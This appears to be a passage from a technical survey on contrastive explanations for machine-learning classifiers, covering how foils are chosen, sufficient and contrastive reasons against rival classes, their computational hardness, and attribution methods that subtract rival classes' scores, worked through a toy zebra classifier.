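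The foils in those two scenarios were also odd. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the foil was flipping it by tossing it in the air. The contrastive explanation therefore included only the fact that the robot had a spatula, not that the first side was ready. Winikoff thinks that participants may not have considered tossing. In the other, a drone with a low battery had agreed to guide a rescue worker but flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it did this *instead of charging* because it was not yet at the station. This was true, but it omitted the low battery, which anyone wondering why the drone wasn't guiding the rescue worker needed to know about.

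A foil can also help people learn, especially if it is a mistake they are likely to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates. A second model, trained on other people's answers, predicted that most people would choose resistance training. The contrastive explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. A one-sided explanation listed only the advantages of pilates.

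Participants answered five questions without help, then 14 in their assigned condition, then another five without help. The table shows their scores on the last five, adjusted for how well they did on the first five.

| Help during the middle 14 questions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
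| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

People learned significantly more from contrasts with the predicted mistake than from one-sided explanations. The evidence that these contrasts also work better than contrasts with a random exercise is weaker (p = 0.09), perhaps because most of the seven exercises were reasonable suggestions for most characters. Contrasts with the participant's own answer did no better than contrasts with the predicted one, even though the participant's own answer is the exact foil. One possible reason is that participants whose answer matched the AI's got a one-sided explanation, since there was nothing to contrast.

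### A procedure for choosing the foil

The simplest way to find out the foil is to ask "rather than what?" Buçinca and colleagues found that participants who had to supply the foil by answering before they saw the AI's suggestion felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than those who saw a predicted foil. But they had to commit to an answer and then read why it was worse than the AI's. Someone who has just asked why a model chose "zebra" only has to add "and not horse", which is probably much less annoying.

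Often the explainer can't ask which foil the reader has in mind, for example when a system sends an automatic message or an auditor writes a report for many readers. The explainer then has to infer the foil from what would have surprised the reader. Besch and Gerstenberg's results suggest asking what else the model could have answered, given everything the reader knows now, including the label. If the label is wrong, the correct label is the obvious candidate. If the reader has suggested a label, that is the natural foil. If neither applies, records of past users' mistakes may show what people tend to expect.

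Many methods use the model's second choice as the foil, but Buçinca and colleagues point out that this reflects the model's view of the task and not necessarily the user's. In the zebra example, horse and okapi tie for second place. A visitor who has never heard of an okapi can't be wondering why the model didn't choose it. The second choice is still useful to a developer who wants to know which classes the model nearly confused.

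If several foils remain plausible, the explainer can offer two or three. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes three types of contrast that can help identify them. A question can compare an object's property with another it might have had (why is the sky blue rather than red?), two objects (why is the car red but the bus yellow?), or one object at two times (why was the water liquid yesterday but solid today?). For a photograph labelled zebra, the corresponding foils are a different label for the same photograph, a similar photograph with a different label, and the label it got before developers retrained the model.

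The most helpful comparison depends on the situation. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, analysed responses from 698 people who had each read about one of six AI decisions and ranked six kinds of explanation for it. Overall, people ranked complete explanations highest. But when an app predicted a late arrival, they rated a comparison with the driver's usual trip about as highly. When a bank refused a loan, they preferred to hear what would have changed the decision, or how the applicant differed from someone who got a loan. Winikoff's survey shows that people's preferences can be a poor guide to an explanation's effects, but these preferences are still a reason not to use one type of contrast for every case.

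An explanation should state its foil, even when the foil seems obvious. A reader who had a different foil in mind can then see that the explanation doesn't answer their question and ask again. If Sutton had said "I rob banks rather than shops because that's where the money is", the reporter would have noticed the misunderstanding.

### Convenient foils

An explainer who is free to choose the foil can also choose one that makes the model look good, deliberately or not. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that explainers may favor foils for which they have a coherent answer, although their experiments didn't test this. A company that wanted to hide the biography classifier's reliance on names and pronouns could compare paralegal only with composer and leave out attorney, and every number in its report would be accurate.

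Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that explanations that highlight a few selected features give decision makers unchecked power. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, examine one form of this problem. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, and there are usually many such changes. In their example, Bob's model rejects Alice's loan application. Bob tells her she would have got the loan if she had earned more and worked for two more years. He has said he prefers explanations with the fewest changes, but he hides one that changes only her gender. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one available by the provider's own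 rule.

Alice can't detect this from the explanation alone, and even an auditor with the code can miss it. In one test, a provider avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming only to minimise the number of changes. The first ten cases showed nothing wrong, but in eight of the first 100, the reported explanation broke the stated rule. A provider can also look at all the explanations first and then announce a respectable rule that favours the one it prefers.

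The explainer can also choose which group to compare a person with. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) shows that a feature can appear to protect an applicant against rejection when the applicant is compared with the whole training set, and argues that the comparison data should fit the question. Suppose an applicant earns €30,000, the average applicant earns €25,000 and the average successful applicant earns €40,000. The applicant's income looks like a strength compared with all applicants but a weakness compared with successful ones. Someone who asks why the bank refused them but accepted others needs the comparison with successful applicants.

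A reader can often spot a convenient foil by checking whether the stated reason also applies to the alternative they had in mind. "Because it has stripes" fails this check for anyone thinking of a tiger. The reader can also check how close the foil came to winning. Tiger's probability in the zebra example is only 0.03, so if nobody asked about tigers, an explanation that compares zebra only with tiger leaves out horse and okapi, which came close to winning. If a provider compares the decision with the second choice in one case and with an unlikely class in the next, the reader should ask what rule the provider uses to choose foils.

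Even a foil chosen in good faith can make a wrong answer look right. In the exercise study, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the foil was an even worse exercise. Participants followed the wrong suggestion 58% of the time, the same rate as with one-sided explanations. A reader should therefore also consider whether the right answer is neither the fact nor the foil.

Hinns and colleagues recommend making providers fix and disclose their procedure in advance instead of trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards. For foils, a provider could commit to using the questioner's foil if there is one, and always adding the model's second choice. If the class set is fixed, a stricter rule is also possible, where the provider publishes a comparison with every other class and lets readers choose. There are usually far too many counterfactual explanations to list, but the zebra model has only three alternatives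 to its answer and the biography classifier has 26.

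## Finding the features that suffice against a given set of classes

Once an explainer has named the foils, the classes the chosen one had to beat, the next task is to find input features that were enough to beat them. The standard definition of a sufficient reason compares the chosen class with every rival at once, but a small change to it lets the explainer specify which rivals to include.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons against chosen rivals

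Let x be the input, c the class the model chose, and K any set of rival classes. A set S of features *suffices for c against K* if, for every input y that has the same values as x on the features in S,

logit of c on y > logit of k on y, for every class k in K

The features outside S can take any values in y. A *sufficient reason for c against K* is a set of features that suffices, but would no longer suffice if any feature were removed. If K contains every rival, this is the standard definition of a sufficient reason.

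Adding classes to K can never make the shortest sufficient reason shorter. The proof takes two lines:

1. If S suffices against K, then c outscores every class in K on every such y, so it also outscores every class in any smaller set J taken from K, and S suffices against J.
2. Every set that suffices against K is therefore among the sets that suffice against J, so the smallest set for J is no larger than the smallest set for K.

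This assumes that adding classes doesn't change the old logits. If engineers retrain the whole network to add a class, the old logits change too, and the shortest reason can become longer or shorter.

The definition also lets an explainer check the rivals one at a time, because S suffices against K exactly when it suffices against each class in K. Combining one sufficient set of features for each rival always gives a set that suffices against K, although it may include unnecessary features.

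A *contrastive reason against K* is a set of features that can be changed, with the others held fixed, so that some class in K scores at least as high as c. It must also be minimal, meaning that no feature can be left out of the set without losing this property.

In the zebra example, zebra's lead over each rival depends on only one or two of the three features (stripes s, hooves h and mane m):

- lead over horse = 2s − 1
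- lead over okapi = 2m − 1
- lead over tiger = 2h + 2m − 1

The table lists every reason for the zebra label on the image that has all three features.

| Rivals in K | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | {stripes} | {stripes} |
| Tiger | {hooves}, {mane} | {hooves, mane} |
| Okapi | {mane} | {mane} |
| Horse, tiger | {stripes, hooves}, {stripes, mane} | {stripes}, {hooves, mane} |
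| Horse, okapi | {stripes, mane} | {stripes}, {mane} |
| Tiger, okapi | {mane} | {mane} |
| Horse, tiger, okapi | {stripes, mane} | {stripes}, {mane} |

Suppose the model starts with only horse and tiger as rivals and its engineers add okapi. The set {stripes, hooves} no longer suffices, because an okapi has both. The shortest reason still has two features, so someone who tracked only its length would miss the change. But adding tiger to horse and okapi changes nothing, because the mane that rules out okapi also rules out tiger.

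### How the two kinds of reason determine each other

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that all the sufficient reasons can be worked out from all the contrastive reasons, and vice versa. One set of features *hits* another if they share at least one feature. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that hit every contrastive reason, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. A set is minimal if removing any feature would leave at least one reason that it no longer hits.

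A set of features S suffices against the classes in K exactly when it contains at least one feature from each contrastive reason. Ignatiev and colleagues derived this from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults, and stated it for the case where K contains every rival. The same argument works for any K. S fails to suffice exactly when some change to the features outside S lets a class in K at least match the predicted class's score. The features outside S then include an entire contrastive reason, so S contains no feature from that reason.

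When the competing classes are horse and tiger, the contrastive reasons for the zebra label are {stripes} and {hooves, mane}. A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each, so the two in the table are {stripes, hooves} and {stripes, mane}. If okapi is added, losing the mane alone is enough to lose the zebra label. {Mane} then replaces {hooves, mane} as a contrastive reason, and {stripes, mane} is the only sufficient reason.

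The rule is a useful check for missing reasons, even in an example from its inventors, Ignatiev and colleagues. They use a decision tree, which applies a series of tests and ends each branch with a class, to predict whether a user will read or skip a text. The tree predicts that the user will read a short text by a known author in a new thread. They give "short and in a new thread" as the only sufficient reason. But the tree predicts that the user will skip all long texts, and short ones only if they are follow-ups by unknown authors. The contrastive reasons are therefore {length} and {thread, author}, so "short and by a known author" is a second sufficient reason.

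A program can use the same rule to list all reasons. It picks a smallest set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive reason found so far, then tests whether that set suffices. If it does, the program removes any unnecessary features and records the rest as a sufficient reason. If it doesn't, the features outside the set contain a new contrastive reason, which the program adds to its list. The program stops when no new candidate sets remain.

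When a feature has more than two values, whether changing it alters the decision can depend on the new value. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) describes an applicant with a low test score, medium grades, a failed essay and a failed interview, whom a model rejects. One contrastive reason is {grades, essay}. Raising the grades to high and passing the essay gets the applicant admitted, but lowering the grades and passing the essay doesn't. An applicant who learns only that the decision depended on grades and essay still doesn't know which changes would lead to admission, so a contrastive explanation should also give the new values.

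### Overtaking the chosen class or winning outright

With a single foil, an explainer might guarantee either that the chosen class stays ahead of the foil or only that the foil doesn't win. The second is easier to guarantee because it still holds if the foil overtakes the chosen class, as long as a third class beats the foil.

Darwiche and Ji take the second approach. To explain why a decision tree did not choose a class c\*, they relabel every branch that ends in a different class as "not c\*" and look for reasons in the resulting two-class tree. Their example has two features, X and Y, and three classes. The input with X = x2 and Y = y1 gets class c2. Changing X gives c1, and changing Y gives c3. Both values are therefore needed to explain "why c2?", but Y = y1 alone explains "why not c3?", because the tree does not choose c3 when only X changes.

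In the zebra example, okapi's logit is 1 + 2s + 2h and tiger's is 1 + 2s, so okapi always scores at least as high as tiger. If ties go to okapi, the model never answers "tiger". Under this approach, no features are then needed to answer "Why not tiger?", even though zebra outscores tiger only when the animal has hooves or a mane. Before the engineers added okapi, the model would have labelled an animal with only stripes "tiger", and the answers to the question were {hooves} and {mane}.

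Adding a class can shorten a reason for "not c\*", because the new class may win some inputs that c\* used to win but can't cause c\* to win any new ones. It can never shorten a reason for c staying ahead. An explanation should therefore state which of the two it guarantees. Someone who wants a different decision needs to know which changes make the foil win, while a developer who wants to know what the model uses to tell two classes apart needs the features that keep one ahead of the other.

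Preventing one decision can also take fewer changes than producing another. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, in *Why this and not that?*, give the example of a large white bird with webbed feet and a pouch under its beak. One rule classifies any bird with a pouch as a pelican. Another classifies a bird as a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or a white body with webbed feet. The pouch is enough to explain "pelican", and without it the bird would no longer be classified as one. To be classified as a seagull, it would also have to be small. Geibinger and colleagues therefore define explanations that answer "why pelican?" and "why not seagull?" together, with a common part for what the two answers share.

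### Two early practical methods

Exact definitions are hard to apply to a network with thousands of input pixels. Two methods from 2018 produced approximate answers, and each handled the competing classes differently.

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrowed a distinction from medicine. A *pertinent positive* is something whose presence is enough to justify a diagnosis, and a *pertinent negative* is something that must be absent for the diagnosis to hold. Cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia, but a patient who has them without sputum or chills most likely has flu.

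To find pertinent negatives in an image x, their method looks for a small addition d that makes another class win. It minimises

a · max(score of the original class − highest score of any other class, −κ) + β · (sum of the sizes of the changes) + (sum of their squares) + γ · (reconstruction error)

where the scores are those of the changed image x + d. The first term falls until another class leads by κ. The next two favour small changes to few pixels. The last uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal images, which reproduces strange ones badly and so penalises unnatural changes. The constants a, β and γ set how much each term counts. For one handwritten 3, the method found a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5.

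The formula compares the original class with whichever other class scores highest after the change, so a user can't ask why the digit was a 3 rather than an 8. The method finds the easiest class to reach, and the explanation should identify that class.

For pertinent positives, the method keeps a few pixels, blanks the rest and checks that the class stays the same. This tests only one way of filling the other pixels, so it guarantees less than a sufficient reason does. Suppose the zebra model had a fourth feature, a saddle, which adds 3 points to horse. The example image has no saddle. Keeping the stripes and the mane and blanking everything else still gives "zebra", by 4 points to 3. But with a saddle, horse would win by 6 points to 4. The sufficient reason is therefore "stripes, a mane and no saddle", and the saddle is a pertinent negative that the blank-filling test for positives can't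 find.

*Foil trees* let the user choose the rival. Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, start with the input and a foil, which can come from the user or be the model's second most likely class. Their method then:

1. collects or generates other inputs and records how the model classifies them;
2. trains a small decision tree to separate the foil from everything else, giving more weight to inputs that resemble the one in question;
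3. finds the end of the branch that contains the input, and the nearest branch end that predicts the foil;
4. removes the conditions that the two branches share, and reports the remaining ones that lead to the foil.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested this method on three small datasets with four kinds of model each, always using the second most likely class as the foil. The explanations averaged 1.33 conditions. The trees agreed well with the models they imitated, with a mean F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.93 out of 1. A short explanation taken from a tree can still be wrong about the model, and the nearest branch may cover only a few unusual inputs. In some cases with diabetes data, the method found no difference between fact and foil.

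Their example dialogue also shows how easily a contrast can be reversed. The system labels an iris "setosa", and the user asks why it is not "versicolor". The system answers that versicolor would need a petal width of at most 0.8 cm and a sepal width above 3.3 cm. These conditions describe setosa much better than versicolor, since setosa has the narrowest petals of the three species in the dataset. The fact and the foil appear to have been swapped. A user can catch this kind of error by changing the input as the explanation suggests and rerunning the model.

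### Why short reasons are hard to find

Finding a sufficient reason involves two tasks, checking whether a set of features suffices and searching for a small set that does. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 2^100 possible sets, and a brute-force check of each one has to try every combination of values for the features outside it.

Both tasks are easy if K contains only one class and the logits are weighted sums of the features, as in the zebra example. For each feature, the explainer calculates how far the chosen class's lead would fall if that feature took its worst possible value. They then free the features with the smallest losses first and stop before the total loss uses up the lead. Zebra leads horse by 1 point and could lose 2 points from the stripes and none from the hooves or mane, so only the stripes have to stay fixed.

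With many rivals, the search becomes hard even for such a simple model. In the zebra example, the set has to contain the stripes to beat horse, the mane to beat okapi, and the hooves or the mane to beat tiger. Each rival has a list of features that beat it, and the set needs at least one from every list. Finding the smallest such set is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

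The task is harder for more complex models. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) brings together known results for different models. The table shows the main results for explaining a single decision against all rivals. "Efficient" means that a polynomial-time method exists, and Σ₂P-hard problems are believed to be harder than NP-complete ones.

| What the explainer wants | Decision tree | Neural network |
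|---|---|---|
| The smallest contrastive reason | Efficient | NP-hard |
| A sufficient reason with no unnecessary feature | Efficient | Hard, because even checking a set is hard |
| The smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | Σ₂P-hard |

Finding a nearly smallest sufficient set of features is also computationally hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves this for ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero, when the set must preserve the decision under all small changes to the rest of the input. Even guaranteeing a set within a factor of almost √n of the smallest is Σ₂P-hard, where n is the number of features.

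These results concern the worst cases, and many practical cases are much easier. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) notes that programs for solving logical constraints routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, although the general problem is NP-hard. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) proves that finding even one sufficient reason is NP-hard for decision lists, which are ordered lists of if-then rules. Yet the program it presents could usually find every reason for the kinds of lists used in practice. Marques-Silva (2022) also reports that exact explanations of random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were faster to compute than approximate ones. Exact methods of this kind cannot yet handle large vision networks.

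A common compromise is to remove features one at a time. The program starts with all of them, frees one, and puts it back only if the rest no longer suffice. After one pass, no unnecessary features remain, but the result may not be the smallest set, and it can depend on the order. Against horse and tiger, a program that tries to free the hooves first ends with {stripes, mane}, while one that tries the mane first ends with {stripes, hooves}. Both sets are correct, but a reader who sees only one may wrongly conclude that the missing feature didn't matter. The explanation should therefore indicate that other sufficient reasons exist or show the features they all share. In this example, they all include the stripes, which are also a contrastive reason on their own.

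### What to put in place of the free features

The strict definition lets the free features take any values, including combinations that never occur. For a photograph, these include random noise or a mane with no animal attached. A network's output on such images is weak evidence of how it works on real ones, but a single exception among them is enough to disqualify a reason. Strict reasons can therefore grow until they include most of the image.

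Bassan and colleagues distinguish three ways to limit the fillings. An explainer can use one fixed filling, such as a blank background, which takes little compute but makes the result depend heavily on the filling chosen. It can allow every small change around the original image, which gives a guarantee only near that image. Or it can draw the fillings from a probability distribution, which gives shorter reasons but no certainty.

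In the probabilistic version, a set of features suffices if fixing those features preserves the decision with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose 95% of photographs showing stripes and hooves also show a mane. Then {stripes, hooves} is enough for "zebra" at the 90% level, although it fails the strict test because of the okapi. A rare competing class has little effect on a probabilistic reason, which is acceptable for a safari app but not for a medical system that must not miss a rare disease.

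Adding rivals still can't shorten the shortest reason at a given probability level, because a class that outscores every rival in a set also outscores every rival in any subset. But checking the rivals one at a time no longer guarantees the same probability of outscoring them all at once. Suppose a set of words in a biography keeps the predicted profession ahead of each of the other 26 professions with 99% probability. The exceptions may differ for each rival, so the probability that the predicted profession stays ahead of all 26 could be as low as 74%.

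Fixing more features can also lower the probability of the model's label. In a hypothetical set of ten photographs, six show stripes and a mane, with the hooves hidden in long grass, two show all three features, and two show hooves and a mane without stripes. The model labels the first eight "zebra" and the last two "horse". With nothing fixed, the probability of "zebra" is 80%, but among the four photographs with visible hooves it is 50%. Removing features one at a time can therefore stop at a set that still contains a smaller sufficient set. *Unifying Formal Explanations* notes that finding a probabilistic reason that contains no smaller one is NP-hard even for decision trees, where the strict version is easy. Bassan, Huang and Katz found efficient methods for sets of features that suffice on average across a whole dataset, even for neural networks. These sets can describe what a model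 generally relies on, but not why it chose a particular label for one image.

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, weight each filling by how likely it is in real data. They consider models that answer yes when a probability reaches a threshold T, and choose a limited number of features that keep the average probability as high as possible. The average reflects how confident the model is, whereas counting unchanged decisions treats 51% and 99% alike. A high average also limits how often the decision can change. If the average is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the decision must stay the same in at least 80% of cases, because the probability is at most 1 in those cases and below 0.5 in the rest. The result depends on how well the explainer can estimate which inputs are likely, which is much harder for photographs than for a table with a few columns.

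Another option, used in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, is to train the network to output both a class and a selection of input features that should suffice for it. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the other features replaced. The training process rewards it for classifying correctly, giving the same class both times and selecting few features. Bassan, Eliav and Gur found that this produced short sufficient sets much faster than searching for them after training, with similar accuracy on the original task. Training on partly replaced inputs also makes them less unusual for the network. But the method can't explain a model already trained without it, and it encourages sufficiency without proving it for each input.

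### Concepts instead of pixels

A small, scattered set of pixels is sometimes enough for a trained network to give a confident answer, but a reader may not learn much from it. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks instead for sufficient and contrastive sets of concepts, such as "forest" or "harbour".

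One method represents each concept as a direction in the internal space of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space, and matches this space to that of the network under study. A program can then erase concepts from the network's internal representation of an image and record which class the network assigns. A sufficient reason is a set of concepts, all of them needed, that keeps the class the same when the program erases other concepts. A contrastive reason is a set of concepts that changes the class when the program erases them.

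With a vocabulary of 300 concepts, checking every combination would be impossible. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring a concept never turns the network away from its original answer. Testing whether a set of concepts suffices then only requires erasing all the others at once and running the last part of the network once. The three-feature zebra model meets this assumption because none of its features reduces zebra's lead over any rival. A concept that mainly supports a rival, like the saddle, could violate it. They give some experimental evidence for the assumption, but no guarantee that it holds for every image.

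Even with concepts, there are too many reasons to read. For photographs of cars that one network classified correctly, one search found an average of about 548 sufficient reasons and 1,602 contrastive reasons per image. For satellite images of lakes that another network labelled as pasture, it found more than 10,000 sufficient reasons per image. Canizales and colleagues therefore count how often each reason occurs across many images and report the most common ones. This helps a developer who wants to know why a network keeps making the same mistake, but the network may have classified an unusual image for a reason that isn't on the list.

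In some images, "forest" alone was enough for the label "deer", and "harbour" alone was enough for "ship". The networks chose among only ten classes, and a forest may be enough to separate a deer from cars, ships and cats. If moose were also a class, forest would probably no longer suffice. A developer can read "forest suffices for deer" as a warning that the network may be relying on the background, but should state the ten classes along with it.

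The results also depend on how the program erases concepts. Canizales and colleagues compared three methods and had to drop one for two of their networks because it often changed the predicted class even when it erased nothing. A basic test before using any such method is to keep every concept and check that the decision stays the same.

### When no part of the input is enough

Every input so far has had the same list of features, so fixing all of them always guarantees the decision. But texts and molecules vary in size, and an explanation that points to part of one doesn't restrict what else the input might contain. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove that this can make sufficient explanations impossible.

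Weinbauer and colleagues show that a method can give a sufficient explanation for every input exactly when no input is part of another with a different label. In their simplest example, a model labels the review "great" positive. The text "not great" contains that whole review but is negative, so neither the review nor any part of it can guarantee the positive label.

In nine of ten datasets of molecules, proteins and texts, some entries were part of another entry with a different label. In a set of film review phrases, 21% of the entries were part of another with the opposite label. In a dataset of enzymes with six classes, the share was only 2.2%, but removing every conflict would mean relabelling 82% of the data, slightly less than giving every enzyme the same label would. Probabilistic reasons don't always help either. For at least one enzyme, no explanation could keep the label the same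 in more than 18% of the cases it applied to.

These conflicts also depend on the competing classes. The phrase "not great" prevents the word "great" from being a sufficient reason for "positive" against "negative", but "great" can still suffice against a third label such as "neutral" if no neutral text contains it. An explainer who can't find a sufficient reason against the full set of classes may therefore still find one against the foil the questioner asked about.

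One class can also have sufficient reasons when another has none. For example, a filter might label a comment "abusive" if it contains a word from a list and "acceptable" otherwise. A listed word is then a sufficient reason for "abusive", whatever else the comment contains. No part of an acceptable comment guarantees "acceptable", because another comment could contain both that part and a listed word.

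A common test misses this difference. It deletes everything outside the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. Any word from an acceptable comment passes, because deleting text never adds a listed word. Weinbauer and colleagues prove that some explanation always passes this test, and that for classes like "acceptable" every explanation does, even an empty one. To find out whether a highlighted word supports "acceptable", an evaluator must also add text, including words that would make the comment abusive.

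## Scoring features against one rival or against all of them

An attribution shows how much each feature contributed, while a sufficient reason only lists features. Attributions also usually take much less computing, so they are often the only practical explanation for a large image model. But many popular methods attribute only the logit of the predicted class, which leaves out the rival classes.

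### Why a single logit can mislead

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) considers a model that, like the zebra classifier, computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features. Adding the same amount to every class's weight for one feature changes that feature's contribution to each logit. But all the logits change by the same amount, so the model makes the same decisions.

For instance, suppose engineers add 10 to the weight that each of the four classes gives to hooves. The logits for the example image rise from 6, 5, 5 and 3 to 16, 15, 15 and 13. Zebra still leads horse by 1 point and still has a probability of 0.56. But in the attribution of the zebra logit, hooves rise from 2 to 12, while stripes and mane stay at 2 each. A reader would conclude that hooves mattered six times as much as stripes, although hooves don't help distinguish a zebra from a horse.

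This happens because softmax is *shift-invariant*. Adding any amount t to all the logits multiplies the top and the bottom of the formula by e^t, which cancels:

e^(logit of c + t) / (sum of e^(logit + t) over every class) = e^(logit of c) / (sum of e^(logit) over every class)

The amount t can even vary from input to input, which affects the many attribution methods that use a *gradient*, the list of rates at which an output changes as each input feature increases. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) points out that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities but very different logit gradients, and therefore different heatmaps. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own, but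 leaves open why such gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image.

Part of the answer may be how networks learn. Training reduces a loss, which is high when the correct class gets a low probability. Lerma and Lucas derive the rate at which this loss changes with each logit. It equals the class's predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. These rates add up to zero across the classes, so a plain gradient-descent step on the last layer never changes the average of the classes' weights. A large shift common to all classes is possible, but ordinary training doesn't tend to create one.

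Features shared by a few similar classes, such as beagles and foxhounds, are a more common problem. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. On a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the logit heatmaps for the blue grosbeak and the grandala were almost identical because both birds have blue bodies.

Scoring features by their effect on a single logit also misses those that help the chosen class by lowering a rival's score. Similarly, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces language models' outputs to their internal components, notes that stopping at the logit misses mechanisms that suppress an answer.

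### Four ways to include the rivals

An explainer can score a feature by subtracting its contribution to one or more rivals from its contribution to the chosen class. Let x be the feature's value, w(c) its weight for the chosen class c, and w(k) its weight for a rival k. The table shows the formulas and the scores for the original zebra model.

| Comparison | Feature's score | Stripes | Hooves | Mane |
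|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single logit) | w(c) · x | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Named foil: horse | (w(c) − w(horse)) · x | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Named foil: okapi | (w(c) − w(okapi)) · x | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Named foil: tiger | (w(c) − w(tiger)) · x | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Strongest rival (*max contrast*) | (w(c) − w(strongest rival)) · x | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Average rival (*mean contrast*) | (w(c) − average of w(k)) · x | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
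| Weighted rivals (*weighted contrast*) | (w(c) − sum of a(k) · w(k)) · x | 0.94 | 0.13 | 1.06 |

In the last row, a(k) is rival k's share of the probability that the chosen class leaves over:

a(k) = e^(logit of k) / (sum of e^(logit) over the rivals)

Horse and okapi each have a share of 0.468, and tiger has 0.063. Stripes separate zebra only from horse, so their weighted score is 2 × 0.468 = 0.94. Hooves separate zebra only from tiger, so they score 2 × 0.063 = 0.13. The mane separates zebra from both okapi and tiger, so it scores 2 × (0.468 + 0.063) = 1.06.

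Max contrast is undefined because horse and okapi tie for second place. Breaking the tie in favour of horse would give 2, 0, 0, while choosing okapi would give 0, 0, 2. Exact ties are rare in large networks, but when two classes nearly tie for second place, a tiny change to the image can swap them and completely change the explanation.

Mean contrast has a different weakness. It counts tiger, with a probability of 0.03, as much as horse, with 0.21. It therefore scores stripes and hooves equally, even though removing the stripes would change the prediction from zebra to horse and removing the hooves wouldn't change it. Removing one feature at a time lowers zebra's probability by 0.32 for the stripes, 0.08 for the hooves and 0.34 for the mane. Weighted contrast ranks the three features in the same order as these drops.

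In a deep network, no single weight connects a pixel to a class, so the explainer replaces each product of weight and feature with an attribution of that class's logit. It subtracts the rivals' attributions in the same way.

Whichever rival the explainer subtracts, a feature can score zero either because it affects both logits equally or because the model never uses it. Hooves, for example, score zero against horse because they add 2 points to both logits. Visser and colleagues therefore report each concept's effect on the chosen class's logit separately from its effect on the foil's. This distinguishes concepts that beagles share with English foxhounds from concepts that the network doesn't use. When the foil was Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed that the network confuses with beagle less often, more concepts raised only the beagle logit.

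### Why explaining the probability gives the weighted contrast

Weighted contrast seems to require a separate attribution for every class, which would be slow with a thousand classes. Wang and Wang prove that, for gradient methods, explaining the chosen class's probability instead of its logit gives the same result up to a constant factor. The proof has four steps, where p is the probability of the chosen class c and p(k) is the probability of rival k:

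1. When c's logit rises slightly, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). When k's logit rises, p falls at the rate p · p(k).
2. A feature affects p through all the logits. By the chain rule, its gradient for p is p(1 − p) · (its gradient for c's logit) − sum of p · p(k) · (its gradient for k's logit).
3. The rivals have a combined probability of 1 − p, and a(k) is rival k's share of it, so p(k) = (1 − p) · a(k).
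4. Substituting this into step 2 gives:

gradient of p = p(1 − p) · [gradient of c's logit − sum of a(k) · (gradient of k's logit)]

The expression in square brackets is the weighted contrast. In the zebra example, p(1 − p) is 0.56 × 0.44, or about 0.246, so the gradients of the probability are 0.23, 0.03 and 0.26. These have the same proportions as the weighted contrasts, 0.94, 0.13 and 1.06.

The factor p(1 − p) doesn't affect the ranking of the features, but it becomes tiny when the model is nearly certain. At a probability of 0.999 it is about 0.001, so the whole heatmap can fade towards zero. Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods that are prone to this problem. Another remedy is to explain the *log odds* of the chosen class:

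ln(p / (1 − p)) = logit of c − ln(sum of e^(logit) over the rivals)

The gradient of this output is exactly the weighted contrast, without the factor. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) uses a version of this output that differs only by a constant, which doesn't change the gradient. The formula also shows that weighted contrast explains why the model chose c rather than all the other classes pooled together.

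A gradient describes small changes, so the scores needn't add up to the full effect of the features. Zebra's log odds are 2.34 higher for the example image than for an image with no features, but the three weighted scores add up to only 2.13. *Integrated gradients*, a method that averages the gradient over intermediate inputs between a baseline and the actual input, gives 0.83, 0.34 and 1.17, which add up to 2.34. Hooves score higher than they did with the single gradient because tiger is as likely as the other rivals at the baseline and becomes less likely than them only as the features appear.

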